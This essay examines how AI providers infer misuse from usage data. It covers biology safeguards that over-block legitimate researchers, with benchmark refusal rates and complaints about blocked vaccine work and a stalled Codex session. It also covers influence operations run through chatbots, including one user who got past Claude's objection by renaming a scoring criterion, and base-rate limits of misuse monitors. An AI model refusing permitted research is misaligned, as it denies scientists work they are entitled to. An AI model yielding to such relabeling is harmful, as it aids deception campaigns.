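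Errors on single messages can add up to a suspicious record. A virologist who sends 200 benign requests a month would get about nine refusals at the BioTIER rate of 4.7%. The real number could be lower, because everyday requests may be easier to recognise as benign than those in the test. But the virologist will probably rephrase the refused requests and try again, as someone testing the safeguards' limits would. A reviewer who sees only an account's number of refusals can't tell the two apart.

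Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. Its classifiers also flagged a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign, and the system sent every flagged request to the less capable Opus 5. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. If the new boundary is roughly right, most of the requests diverted at launch were harmless.

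Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. That is reassuring but vague, and a large drop in diversions doesn't by itself show how much dangerous material now gets through. The classifier still diverted work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

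### What biologists say about over-blocking

Some biologists have complained that safeguards stop legitimate work. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes responding to a call from Nigeria's federal government for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance on designing one, and was left asking whether a model could ever recognise good intentions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex describes leaving it to work overnight on research before a deadline. Codex stopped without warning and showed a message suggesting that eligible researchers apply for Trusted Access. The user had reported much the same problem about a year earlier.

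Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that with frontier AI, "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle helped write the benchmark that the article introduces, so he was already interested in the problem. People who have no trouble are also less likely to write about it. Such accounts show that over-blocking happens, and OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for beneficial research. None of this shows how often over-blocking happens.

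*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It tested 19 models on the same 141 biology research prompts, in groups of three that framed the task the same way and differed only in biological risk. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the models and the policies behind them. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about the user unless one knows how readily that model refuses. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of prompts that they should have refused, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement.

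The benchmark Boyle worked on, described in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), tests judgement more directly. It contains 61 routine analyses from published research and 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. A model will do badly on the first set if it refuses whenever it recognises a dangerous topic, and on the second if it accepts every plausible explanation.

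### Verified access

Trusted-access programmes try to reduce both kinds of error by checking the user before the work begins. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for information about themselves and their proposed uses. Approved organisations can get some dual-use help from OpenAI's general models that the monitor would otherwise block. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

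OpenAI reserves its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for organisations that work to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since September 11, 2026.

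Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers more permissive safeguards. They can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two have different safeguards, so what the model will do for a biologist depends partly on who the biologist is.

Verification lets a provider compare a user's later activity with the work they described when they applied. If a laboratory that applied to work on flu vaccines starts asking about toxins, the change is more suspicious than it would be on an anonymous account. The provider can also call the laboratory. A good explanation might settle the matter in an afternoon, and the laboratory could keep its account in the meantime.

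But a provider can verify where someone works much more easily than what they intend. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would presumably have passed a check of his institution. OpenAI includes insiders among the actors it plans for, so it makes sense that it keeps monitoring trusted organisations.

Verification can also exclude honest people. OpenAI's special access programme admits select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. A large drug company can meet these conditions more easily than a small university laboratory or an independent researcher. If a provider treats a lack of verification as suspicious, it will partly be measuring whether users have the staff to complete the application.

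### Why usage can't show uplift

A complete record of a user's conversations doesn't show uplift, which is how much more the user achieved with the model than they would have without it. This is true even if an investigator knows exactly what the user wanted. The provider sees only part of what happened with the model and can't observe what the same person would have achieved with textbooks, colleagues or a search engine.

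An experiment can estimate how many people would have succeeded without the model by randomly assigning participants to work with or without it. For example, if 30 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory task with the model and 22 of another 100 complete it using only the internet, the estimated uplift is 8 percentage points. About 22 of the 30 would probably have succeeded without the model. But the first group's conversations might show all 100 receiving clear and correct answers, so someone who read only those conversations could easily credit the model with all 30 successes.

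The orthopoxvirus application is a real example of this difficulty. Claude drafted it in about an hour, which surely saved time. But an experienced virologist could have written it without Claude, and might spend most of the project in the laboratory either way. Nobody can calculate from the conversation how much sooner the research will finish, if it happens at all.

Usage data can sometimes set an upper limit on how much a model helped. If a classifier blocks every answer about a particular task, the model has given almost no direct help with it. This applies to the blocked chikungunya requests, but not to the editing Claude did later or to help from other companies' models.

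Providers therefore rely on tests of what a model can do. Anthropic's capability assessments indicated that a malicious user could gain significant uplift from Fable 5. Such tests can justify precautions before anyone has caused harm. In 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reported that the company had activated biological safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

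A capability test is only a proxy for comparing people with and without the model, and its results need interpretation. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for relying largely on subjective evidence, and notes that the company had not disclosed any independent assessment. It recommends that Anthropic let outside experts check the main claims or assess the risk themselves.

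## Inferring influence operations from usage

The topic of a request is even less useful for finding influence operations than for finding biological misuse, because so many people use AI models to write about politics. Anthropic defines these operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse with the intent to deceive or covertly influence people, typically while concealing who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a similar definition. Under either definition, whether a post is legitimate can depend on who is behind it and whether readers know that, which is seldom clear from the text alone.

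### Why the requests look ordinary

One Kenyan user had Claude turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 tweets, written to look like spontaneous comments. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart. The user also promoted retail brands with the same template, word for word. A classifier based only on the form of the requests could not have distinguished the political tweets from the retail promotions.

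Influence operations can also look like ordinary journalism, translation or office work. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic produced material that mostly read like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Someone who writes in Chinese and asks for English text may be a propagandist, but is much more likely to be a student or an exporter. A group in China that posed as Americans had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

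### Signals that have exposed operations

The same group wrote in the voices of invented immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors, all supposedly living in the United States. Novelists and marketing teams also invent people, so the purpose of the personas matters. This group used them to send messages urging a real YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about American policy failures.

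A mismatch between the language of the prompts and the claimed identity can also be a sign of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who wrote emails on behalf of a Hong Kong consultancy. They prompted in the Simplified characters of mainland China instead of the Traditional ones typical of Hong Kong, and worked mostly during mainland business hours. But many immigrants also prompt in their first language. The signal is stronger if the user asks the model to hide the mismatch, although a job applicant may also want English that sounds native.

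The most informative signal is probably the work reports that some users upload. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report named a hashtag, and OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it on several platforms. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the upload had revealed an operation that was running without those models.

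Reports that people write for a boss or a client need checking, because the writers have a reason to exaggerate. For example, a Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had dashboards showing millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

A fixed output template can connect requests on unrelated subjects. One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Content marketers also use templates, so the format shows automation rather than deception. The program's name, "fake_news_3.py", and the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake" were clearer evidence of intent.

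Investigators can also search for a model's output on public websites. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Six matches from one batch are very unlikely to be a coincidence, though a single match between short posts might be. Light editing can defeat an exact search. In an operation in Argentina, an article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that somebody had removed the em dashes, perhaps to make it look less like AI writing. A search that tolerates small differences would still find it.

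A match shows where a text ended up but not how it got there. OpenAI could not determine how the Rybar tweets reached the six accounts, none of which had a declared connection to the network.

### Four investigations, from lead to ban

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned two clusters of accounts that likely originated in China. It did not say what first drew its attention to them. OpenAI knew from usage data that users in both clusters prompted in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Users in the first cluster, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", asked for comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They also uploaded a report on how to run believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts. Users in the second, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for cartoons about American trade policy that showed President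 Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters.

The evidence that this material was posted came from X, where OpenAI matched texts and images to accounts that were likely fake. The evidence for a related group of accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, also came only from X. None of their posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to the second cluster because they reposted that cluster's material and accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within a few hours. This link is weaker than an exact text match, and OpenAI was the target of the claims, so another company's assessment would help. X did suspend the accounts that had quoted the tweet, apparently on its own initiative.

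OpenAI's investigation of a fake research institute began with AI-generated social media posts. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. One user also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of what those channels were doing.

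The institute's website was the core of the operation, but usage data revealed little about it because its articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had to examine the site itself, and found that the operators had copied 34 of the 36 articles it checked from elsewhere. They had attributed one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. An article about Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of the Slavic word for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname, which comes from its parties' colours. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not explain why a handful of real people in Israel seemed to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions.

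Anthropic found the largest fake news network it has identified while investigating influence operations. One account used Claude to write articles and rewrite real ones for about 70 websites. Each prompt specified the same structured format, exact character limits and three or four internal links. The account also rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. These usage records showed mass production, but it was the websites that showed the supposedly independent newsrooms were connected. Their domains were all registered from France within a ten-week period and hosted on one system. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The network produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake X accounts helped spread its work.

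Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and banned it. Anthropic says the agency changed its politics according to who was paying, but could not confirm who any of the customers were. The articles were designed to rank well in search engines, which would also suit a simpler business than selling political content to customers. Anthropic notes a heavy focus on Congo, which may point to a customer there, but the 318 articles on Congo made up less than 4% of the total.

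Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic case began with a tip from two outside groups, INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic then found an account whose user told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into stories for a radio station, Lengo Songo. The user also had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and forge government documents. When Claude objected to the political part of the scoring, the user gave that part a neutral name and continued.

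Claude's records could reveal these instructions, but not who founded the station. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, and the outside researchers also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Because the same researchers supplied the first lead, their confirmation isn't fully independent. The contracts and instructions are better evidence, since the researchers could not have seen them. Anthropic removed the account and used what it had learned to build automated detectors.

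Anthropic learned of two of the nine operations in its September report from tips. One tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a user it had previously banned in a Kenyan operation. OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta. Tips are valuable because a social media company or a journalist sees the published result, while the AI provider sees only requests that may look like anyone else's.

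### Measuring how far an operation spread

An AI provider can see an operation while someone is still planning it and writing the material, before a social media company has anything to examine. But Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation is live. To estimate reach, both companies use a scale that Ben Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, proposed in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations by how many platforms and communities they reach:

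| Category | Where the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan tweets |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM's news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end) |
| Four | Mainstream media | Central African radio operation |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians and other prominent people | None of the cases here |
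| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the cases here |

Researchers can apply the scale quickly because it uses public evidence and, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains, doesn't require them to measure changes in the targets' behaviour. A high category therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The Central African operation reached Category Four partly because a station that Wagner had founded broadcast its content every day. Getting on the air there is much less impressive than persuading an independent newspaper to print a false story.

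The scale can also underrate operations that target a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that want to go viral, but not those that try to build relationships or join communities. In one Anthropic case, involving an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the operators had Claude copy a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 Telegram posts, then talk to his contacts as if it were him. They compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two, although being deceived by a supposed friend may affect someone far more than seeing a viral post.

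A provider can't predict a post's reach from its text. Of the six Rybar tweets that OpenAI found, one from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers had 57.

Low reach doesn't prove that a provider stopped an operation in time, either. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM's network before the sites could build a real audience. But the sites were already publishing together in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. The network therefore had more than two months to find readers and may have failed to attract them.

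### What supports an attribution

Attribution includes establishing where the users are, who employs them and whether a government directs the work. For "Data Center Bandwagon", OpenAI judged that the operators likely belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. In "Tech and Tariffs", the users used police terminology and requested content favourable to China, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) preserved this difference, though a reader who sees only "China-linked" in a headline would miss it.

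Content that favours a government or party is weak evidence that the government or party ordered the work. All the Bangladeshi operation's stories supported the Awami League, yet Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the operation. The evidence was much stronger for three Iranian operations, whose users named their institutions and roles in conversation and produced documents with official branding. Public sources also confirmed some of these users' identities.

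The companies express their confidence in words. OpenAI says the Burke Institute accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, while Anthropic has "high confidence" that its state-media users passed Claude's work to Russian outlets. OpenAI's June report gives no probability for "likely", which makes a chain of such judgements hard to interpret. If a conclusion depends on three independent judgements, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51%. Judgements about one group usually support each other, so the real figure may be higher, but a reader can't calculate it.

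Outsiders can check the public part of a case. They can compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals, and Anthropic publishes samples of the domains and X accounts it found. But only the provider can see the prompts, login records and uploaded reports, and attribution usually depends on those. A hostile article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *美国民众反对建数据中心，OpenAI竟泼脏水称：背后是中国捣鬼* (2026), wrongly claims that OpenAI's only evidence was that some accounts used Chinese. OpenAI also described work reports and matching posts, though readers have to trust its account of the reports.

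The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) calls the timing convenient for OpenAI, which wants more data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks partly foreign. That interest is a reason to want outside evidence, though OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign's success. Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that his team saw no sign the operation had succeeded.

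Others have made much bigger claims from worse evidence. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data centre in Utah, said his team had examined IP addresses and found "two cells" working for China. He named a political consultancy and a non-profit called Alliance for a Better Utah, and both denied it. An IP address can help show which network somebody used, but not who pays them. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the non-profit's revenue was around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years in the past decade.

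### Could lawful political speech get someone banned?

The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts linked to legitimate news stories and promoted an opinion that many Americans share. Michigan Public cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, while Axios cites another poll that puts opposition at 32%. Even 32% is tens of millions of people. A detector trained on the operation's posts could easily learn to recognise the opinion and then flag Utah residents who want help with a letter to the council.

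Such mistakes would also give companies a way to discredit their critics. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (2026), Nickel, Khorram and Wendler expected OpenAI's findings to fuel claims of foreign meddling in the debate. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), Greenpeace's Tim Donaghy says corporations blame "outside agitators" when they want to avoid legitimate criticism.

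The companies answer that they judge deception and coordination rather than opinion. Their definitions of influence operations and many of the cases support this. Anthropic acted against operations that favoured governments and others that favoured oppositions, and LKM's network took both sides. OpenAI objected to the data-centre posts because people in China had pretended to be Americans, which would be deceptive even if every claim about electricity prices were true.

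But coordination is also normal in politics. A campaign group may give 50 volunteers a script, and the resulting posts will look much like the Kenyan tweets. The difference is whether 50 people have agreed to post them, and the provider can't tell that from a request for 50 posts. It is also unclear whether the companies look equally hard everywhere. None of the nine operations in Anthropic's report originated in the United States, which may reflect where such operations come from or where investigators look.

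The hardest test is four accounts that Anthropic banned for producing Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used one of them to write articles that other outlets repeated, so a single claim seemed to have several independent sources. The editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service and supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent. Both cases fit the companies' answer well, because readers could not tell where the material came from.

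Deception is harder to establish for a third user, who worked for a Russian state-owned outlet and used Claude to turn news agency, intelligence service and defence ministry material into captions, headlines and voiceover scripts. An editor at any state-funded broadcaster might do the same. If the outlet published the material under its own name, viewers could tell who was behind it, even if it was propaganda. Anthropic says that the users tried to conceal their identities, but hiding from an AI provider is different from deceiving an audience. It also says that one user told Claude to present unverified claims as confirmed, but doesn't say which user. If it was this one, there was deception. Otherwise, the published evidence suggests that Anthropic banned this user for working for Russian state media. That may be a defensible policy, but it doesn't depend on whether the user deceived anyone.

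## Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

Anthropic's investigators could examine the Russian state-media accounts one by one because there were only four. A detector that scans every account produces a much longer list of suspects. If misuse is rare, most of the people on that list are innocent, even if the detector is very accurate.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people seriously misusing the model. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 of the 100 misusers, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 accounts, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only 95 of the 10,095 flagged accounts belong to misusers, so the precision is about 0.9%.

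Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence, gives the same result. If π is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here πs is the share of all accounts that the detector flags correctly, and (1 − π)f is the share it flags wrongly. When π is 0.00001, the first share is about 0.00001 and the second is about 0.001, so the detector wrongly flags roughly a hundred accounts for each one it flags correctly.

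The rule is easier to apply with odds. Before the flag, the odds that an account belongs to a misuser are about 1 to 100,000. The flag has a likelihood ratio of s/f, or 950, which would be a very strong signal in biology or politics. Multiplying the odds by 950 raises them to about 1 to 105, so a flagged account is still very unlikely to belong to a misuser.

The formula also shows that reducing false positives would improve precision far more than catching more misuse would. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it. For at least half the flags to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one innocent account in 105,000.

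The detector is much better at clearing people. It misses five misusers among nearly 10 million unflagged accounts, so an unflagged account has about a one in two million chance of belonging to a misuser.

### Adding a second stage

Providers often check the first score with a second, more thorough detector, as OpenAI does in biology. Suppose the provider in the example adds a second detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. How much this helps depends on how often the second detector repeats the first one's mistakes.

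| | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second stage whose errors are independent | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| With a second stage that passes 20% of the first stage's false alarms | about 86 | about 2,000 | 4% |

The 1% false-positive rate applies to innocent accounts in general, but the 10,000 that reach the second stage aren't typical, because something about them already looked like misuse. A toxicologist's questions about lethal doses, for example, may trigger both stages for the same reason. In the formula for two stages, f must therefore be the first stage's false-positive rate multiplied by the share of its false alarms that the second stage also flags.

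A provider can measure that share fairly easily by running the second stage on flagged accounts that reviewers have already cleared. If the second stage's errors are independent of the first's, it should flag about five of 500 such accounts. If it flags 100, the last row of the table applies.

The errors will probably be more independent if the two stages use different evidence. A second language model that reads the same conversation is likely to flag the same vocabulary. Payment records or a verified workplace might clear the toxicologist, although either could mislead for other reasons.

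A second stage cannot recover the five misusers the first one missed. Each additional stage improves precision by discarding flags, and some of the discarded flags will be correct.

### Intrusion detectors and terrorists

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' rule to systems that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. In its imagined small office, computers produce a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each affect about ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000.

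With perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of the alarms would be real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the figure falls only to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

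Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour produced so many false alarms that only between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 would have been real. The best detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but detection rates fell sharply when testers used previously unseen attacks. Axelsson wrote that proving detectors could never be good enough would take as much work as proving that they could.

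Axelsson also argued that operators would stop paying attention well before the number of alarms became unmanageable. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Nobody had tested this in computer security, and it seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Axelsson was thinking of one security officer with other duties. Sorting alarms was part of the job for the English epidemiologists described earlier, who judged that only about one alarm in 1,000 required public health action.

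After September 2001, the same arithmetic came up in a political dispute about searching government and commercial records for terrorists. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against such searches in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They argued that credit card companies can learn what fraud looks like from a huge number of examples, but that there have been too few terrorist attacks to reveal a reliable pattern, so searching for one would waste investigators' time on innocent people. They preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections.

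*Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, a 2008 report by the US National Research Council, largely agreed. It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. It accepted that searching for patterns could help people decide where to investigate, as long as nobody was arrested or lost rights because of a match alone.

In *Information Awareness* (2003), the computer scientists David Jensen, Matthew Rattigan and Hannah Blau argued that critics of data mining had based their calculations on a single classifier that judges each person once and in isolation. A realistic system could examine people in several stages and use the links between people. The second stage in the example raises precision from 0.9% to 46%, but only if its errors are independent of the first stage's, and someone has to check whether they are.

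AI providers have better evidence than counterterrorism analysts did, because a conversation can reveal a person's intent far more directly than airline bookings can. They also have many examples of spam and of attempts to copy their models. But they have almost no examples of misuse involving biological weapons, so Jonas and Harper's objection still applies to the misuse that matters most.

### Why benchmark scores look better

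Most published tests contain far more misuse than real traffic does. For example, Magnet's precision of about 95% comes from 336 scenarios that Isak and Dressman call balanced, though they don't state how many were attacks. The published scores for all three detectors they compared correspond to whole numbers of cases if half the scenarios were attacks, which suggests that half were.

The counts and the last column below do not come from Isak and Dressman. They follow from the published scores under that assumption.

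| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | Innocent cases flagged (of 168) | F1 in the test | Precision with one attacker per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 61.0% | 0.25% |
| Compression | 121 | 7 | 81.8% | 0.17% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 84.0% | 0.21% |

Magnet raised six false alarms among 168 innocent cases, a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, Magnet would flag about 476 innocent users for every attacker it caught.

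Magnet's false-positive rate on real traffic may be lower, because some of the innocent cases were failed attempts to generate an attack, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary use. But even if the rate were ten times lower, Magnet's precision would be only about 2%.

The ranking of the detectors also changes: judging each session separately gave by far the worst F1 score in the test, but at the lower base rate it would have the highest precision and the highest F1. An F1 score from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to which detector a provider should use. This doesn't show that the simplest detector is the best one, because the difference between three false alarms and six could easily be due to chance.

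*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), from Oxford, collects about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some of them harmful. It avoids F1 because misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. Instead, it reports recall at a fixed limit on the false-positive rate, which represents the number of false alarms a company can review. Unlike F1, these two quantities don't change with the share of harmful transcripts.

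Pramod and colleagues set the limit on the false-alarm rate at 10%. That is reasonable for comparing monitors but far too high for the provider in the example, because it would allow a million false alarms. A monitor that does well at a 10% limit may catch very little at 0.01%, so a provider needs results at a limit it could use.

Researchers also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but it can still be misleading. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues propose reached an AUC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocuous parts. If a detector had that AUC on the 10 million accounts, the average misuser would rank above 95% of innocent users, but about 500,000 innocent accounts would still rank higher.

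Small tests can't establish a very low false-positive rate. In experiments by Alfano and colleagues, a monitor based on the language model GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.12%, which is higher than the rate in the example. By the same method, showing that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 384,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

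A provider can estimate its detector's false-positive rate much better from its own traffic. Since nearly all accounts are innocent, the share of accounts the detector flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate. In the example, the detector flags 0.101% of all accounts, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%.

### What exactly is the detector flagging?

Sensitivity and false-positive rates are meaningful only if you know what is being counted. Alfano and colleagues' monitor caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, which are passages that each contain one request, action or explanation. But they set its 5% false-positive limit for whole traces, which are records of complete sessions. In the final test, it flagged 5.44% of the harmless traces.

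Bayes' rule can't combine 93.1% and 5.44%, because the first is a share of chunks and the second a share of sessions. Alfano and colleagues had good reason to count false alarms by session, since a single false flag can interrupt someone's work. Their test set averaged about 19 chunks per trace. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, about 62% of innocent sessions of that length would contain at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 5% of those sessions, the monitor could flag only about 0.27% of harmless chunks.

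False alarms also accumulate when a provider evaluates whole accounts instead of single sessions. At the same threshold, the monitor flagged only 0.56% of the 3,217 coding sessions, but a programmer with 100 such sessions would have a 43% chance of at least one flag if the errors were independent.

False alarms are almost certainly not spread evenly among users. Most programmers may never trigger the monitor, while a few who work on security trigger it every week. This unevenness would reduce the number of innocent people on the list of flagged users, but those few would look like persistent offenders, as would a virologist whose requests are repeatedly refused.

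Sensitivity also rises with the size of the unit. If a detector catches half of all harmful sessions, and we again assume independence, an attacker who needs five such sessions has about a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. The provider therefore has to measure both rates again for accounts instead of reusing the rates from a test on passages or sessions.

False alarms also accumulate over time. If the detector in the example ran once a month and flagged a different 0.1% of innocent accounts each time, it would flag about 120,000 of them in a year.

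The false-positive rate also depends on which innocent people use the service. At the same threshold, the monitor's rate was about ten times higher on the test traces than on the coding sessions. The test traces were meant to be difficult, and many concerned cybersecurity. A provider with many security companies as customers should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

### How sure does a provider need to be?

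A precision of 0.9% does not make a detector useless. Whether it is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag.

Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a misuser. Let c_f be the cost of acting against an innocent user, and c_m the cost of failing to act against a misuser. If the provider acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_f, because it makes a mistake only if the user is innocent. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × c_m. Acting is therefore better when

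p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_f

which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

Human review of an innocent user's account uses some staff time and takes away some of the user's privacy. If missing a misuser is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing an innocent user, review is justified when the probability of misuse is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The accounts flagged by the first stage have an average probability of 0.9%, so it makes sense to review them.

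A ban harms an innocent user much more, especially one whose business depends on the model. If a miss is only nine times as bad as a wrongful ban, the precision threshold for banning is 10%. The two-stage detector exceeds this with 46% precision if the stages' errors are independent, but its precision is only 4% if the second stage repeats 20% of the first stage's mistakes. So a provider that hasn't measured how often the two stages make the same mistakes doesn't know whether it can justify banning people automatically.

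These precisions are averages. An account that barely crossed the detector's cutoff is less likely to belong to a misuser than one with a very high score, so the provider should ideally apply the rule to each account's own probability.

The harm assigned to a miss, c_m, should include only what the action would prevent. Anthropic banned the operator of the chikungunya platform, but the operator was back within days. If a ban only delays someone for a week, c_m is small and the threshold for a ban should be higher, unless the ban has other benefits.

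Staff time also limits how many flagged accounts a team can review. At 20 minutes each, the 10,095 flagged accounts would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. A team with 500 hours could review only 1,500 of them, so it should start with the most suspicious. The second stage would reduce the work to about 62 hours if its errors were independent, and to about 700 if they overlapped as in the last row of the table.

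For a police referral, p has a different meaning. A provider that bans someone for violent content needs to know whether the user broke its rules, but to justify calling the police, it needs to estimate whether the user will hurt someone. Many people write things that break the rules, and very few of them attack anyone, so a provider can be almost certain that a user broke its rules while thinking an attack very unlikely.

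The threshold for a referral can still be low because the harm is serious. Suppose that failing to stop an attack is 1,000 times as bad as sending police to an innocent person's home, but that the police could stop only one in 20 of the attackers reported to them. Then c_m is effectively 50 times c_f, and the threshold is about 2%. People will disagree about these numbers, but anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly assuming values for them.

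### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and finally herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

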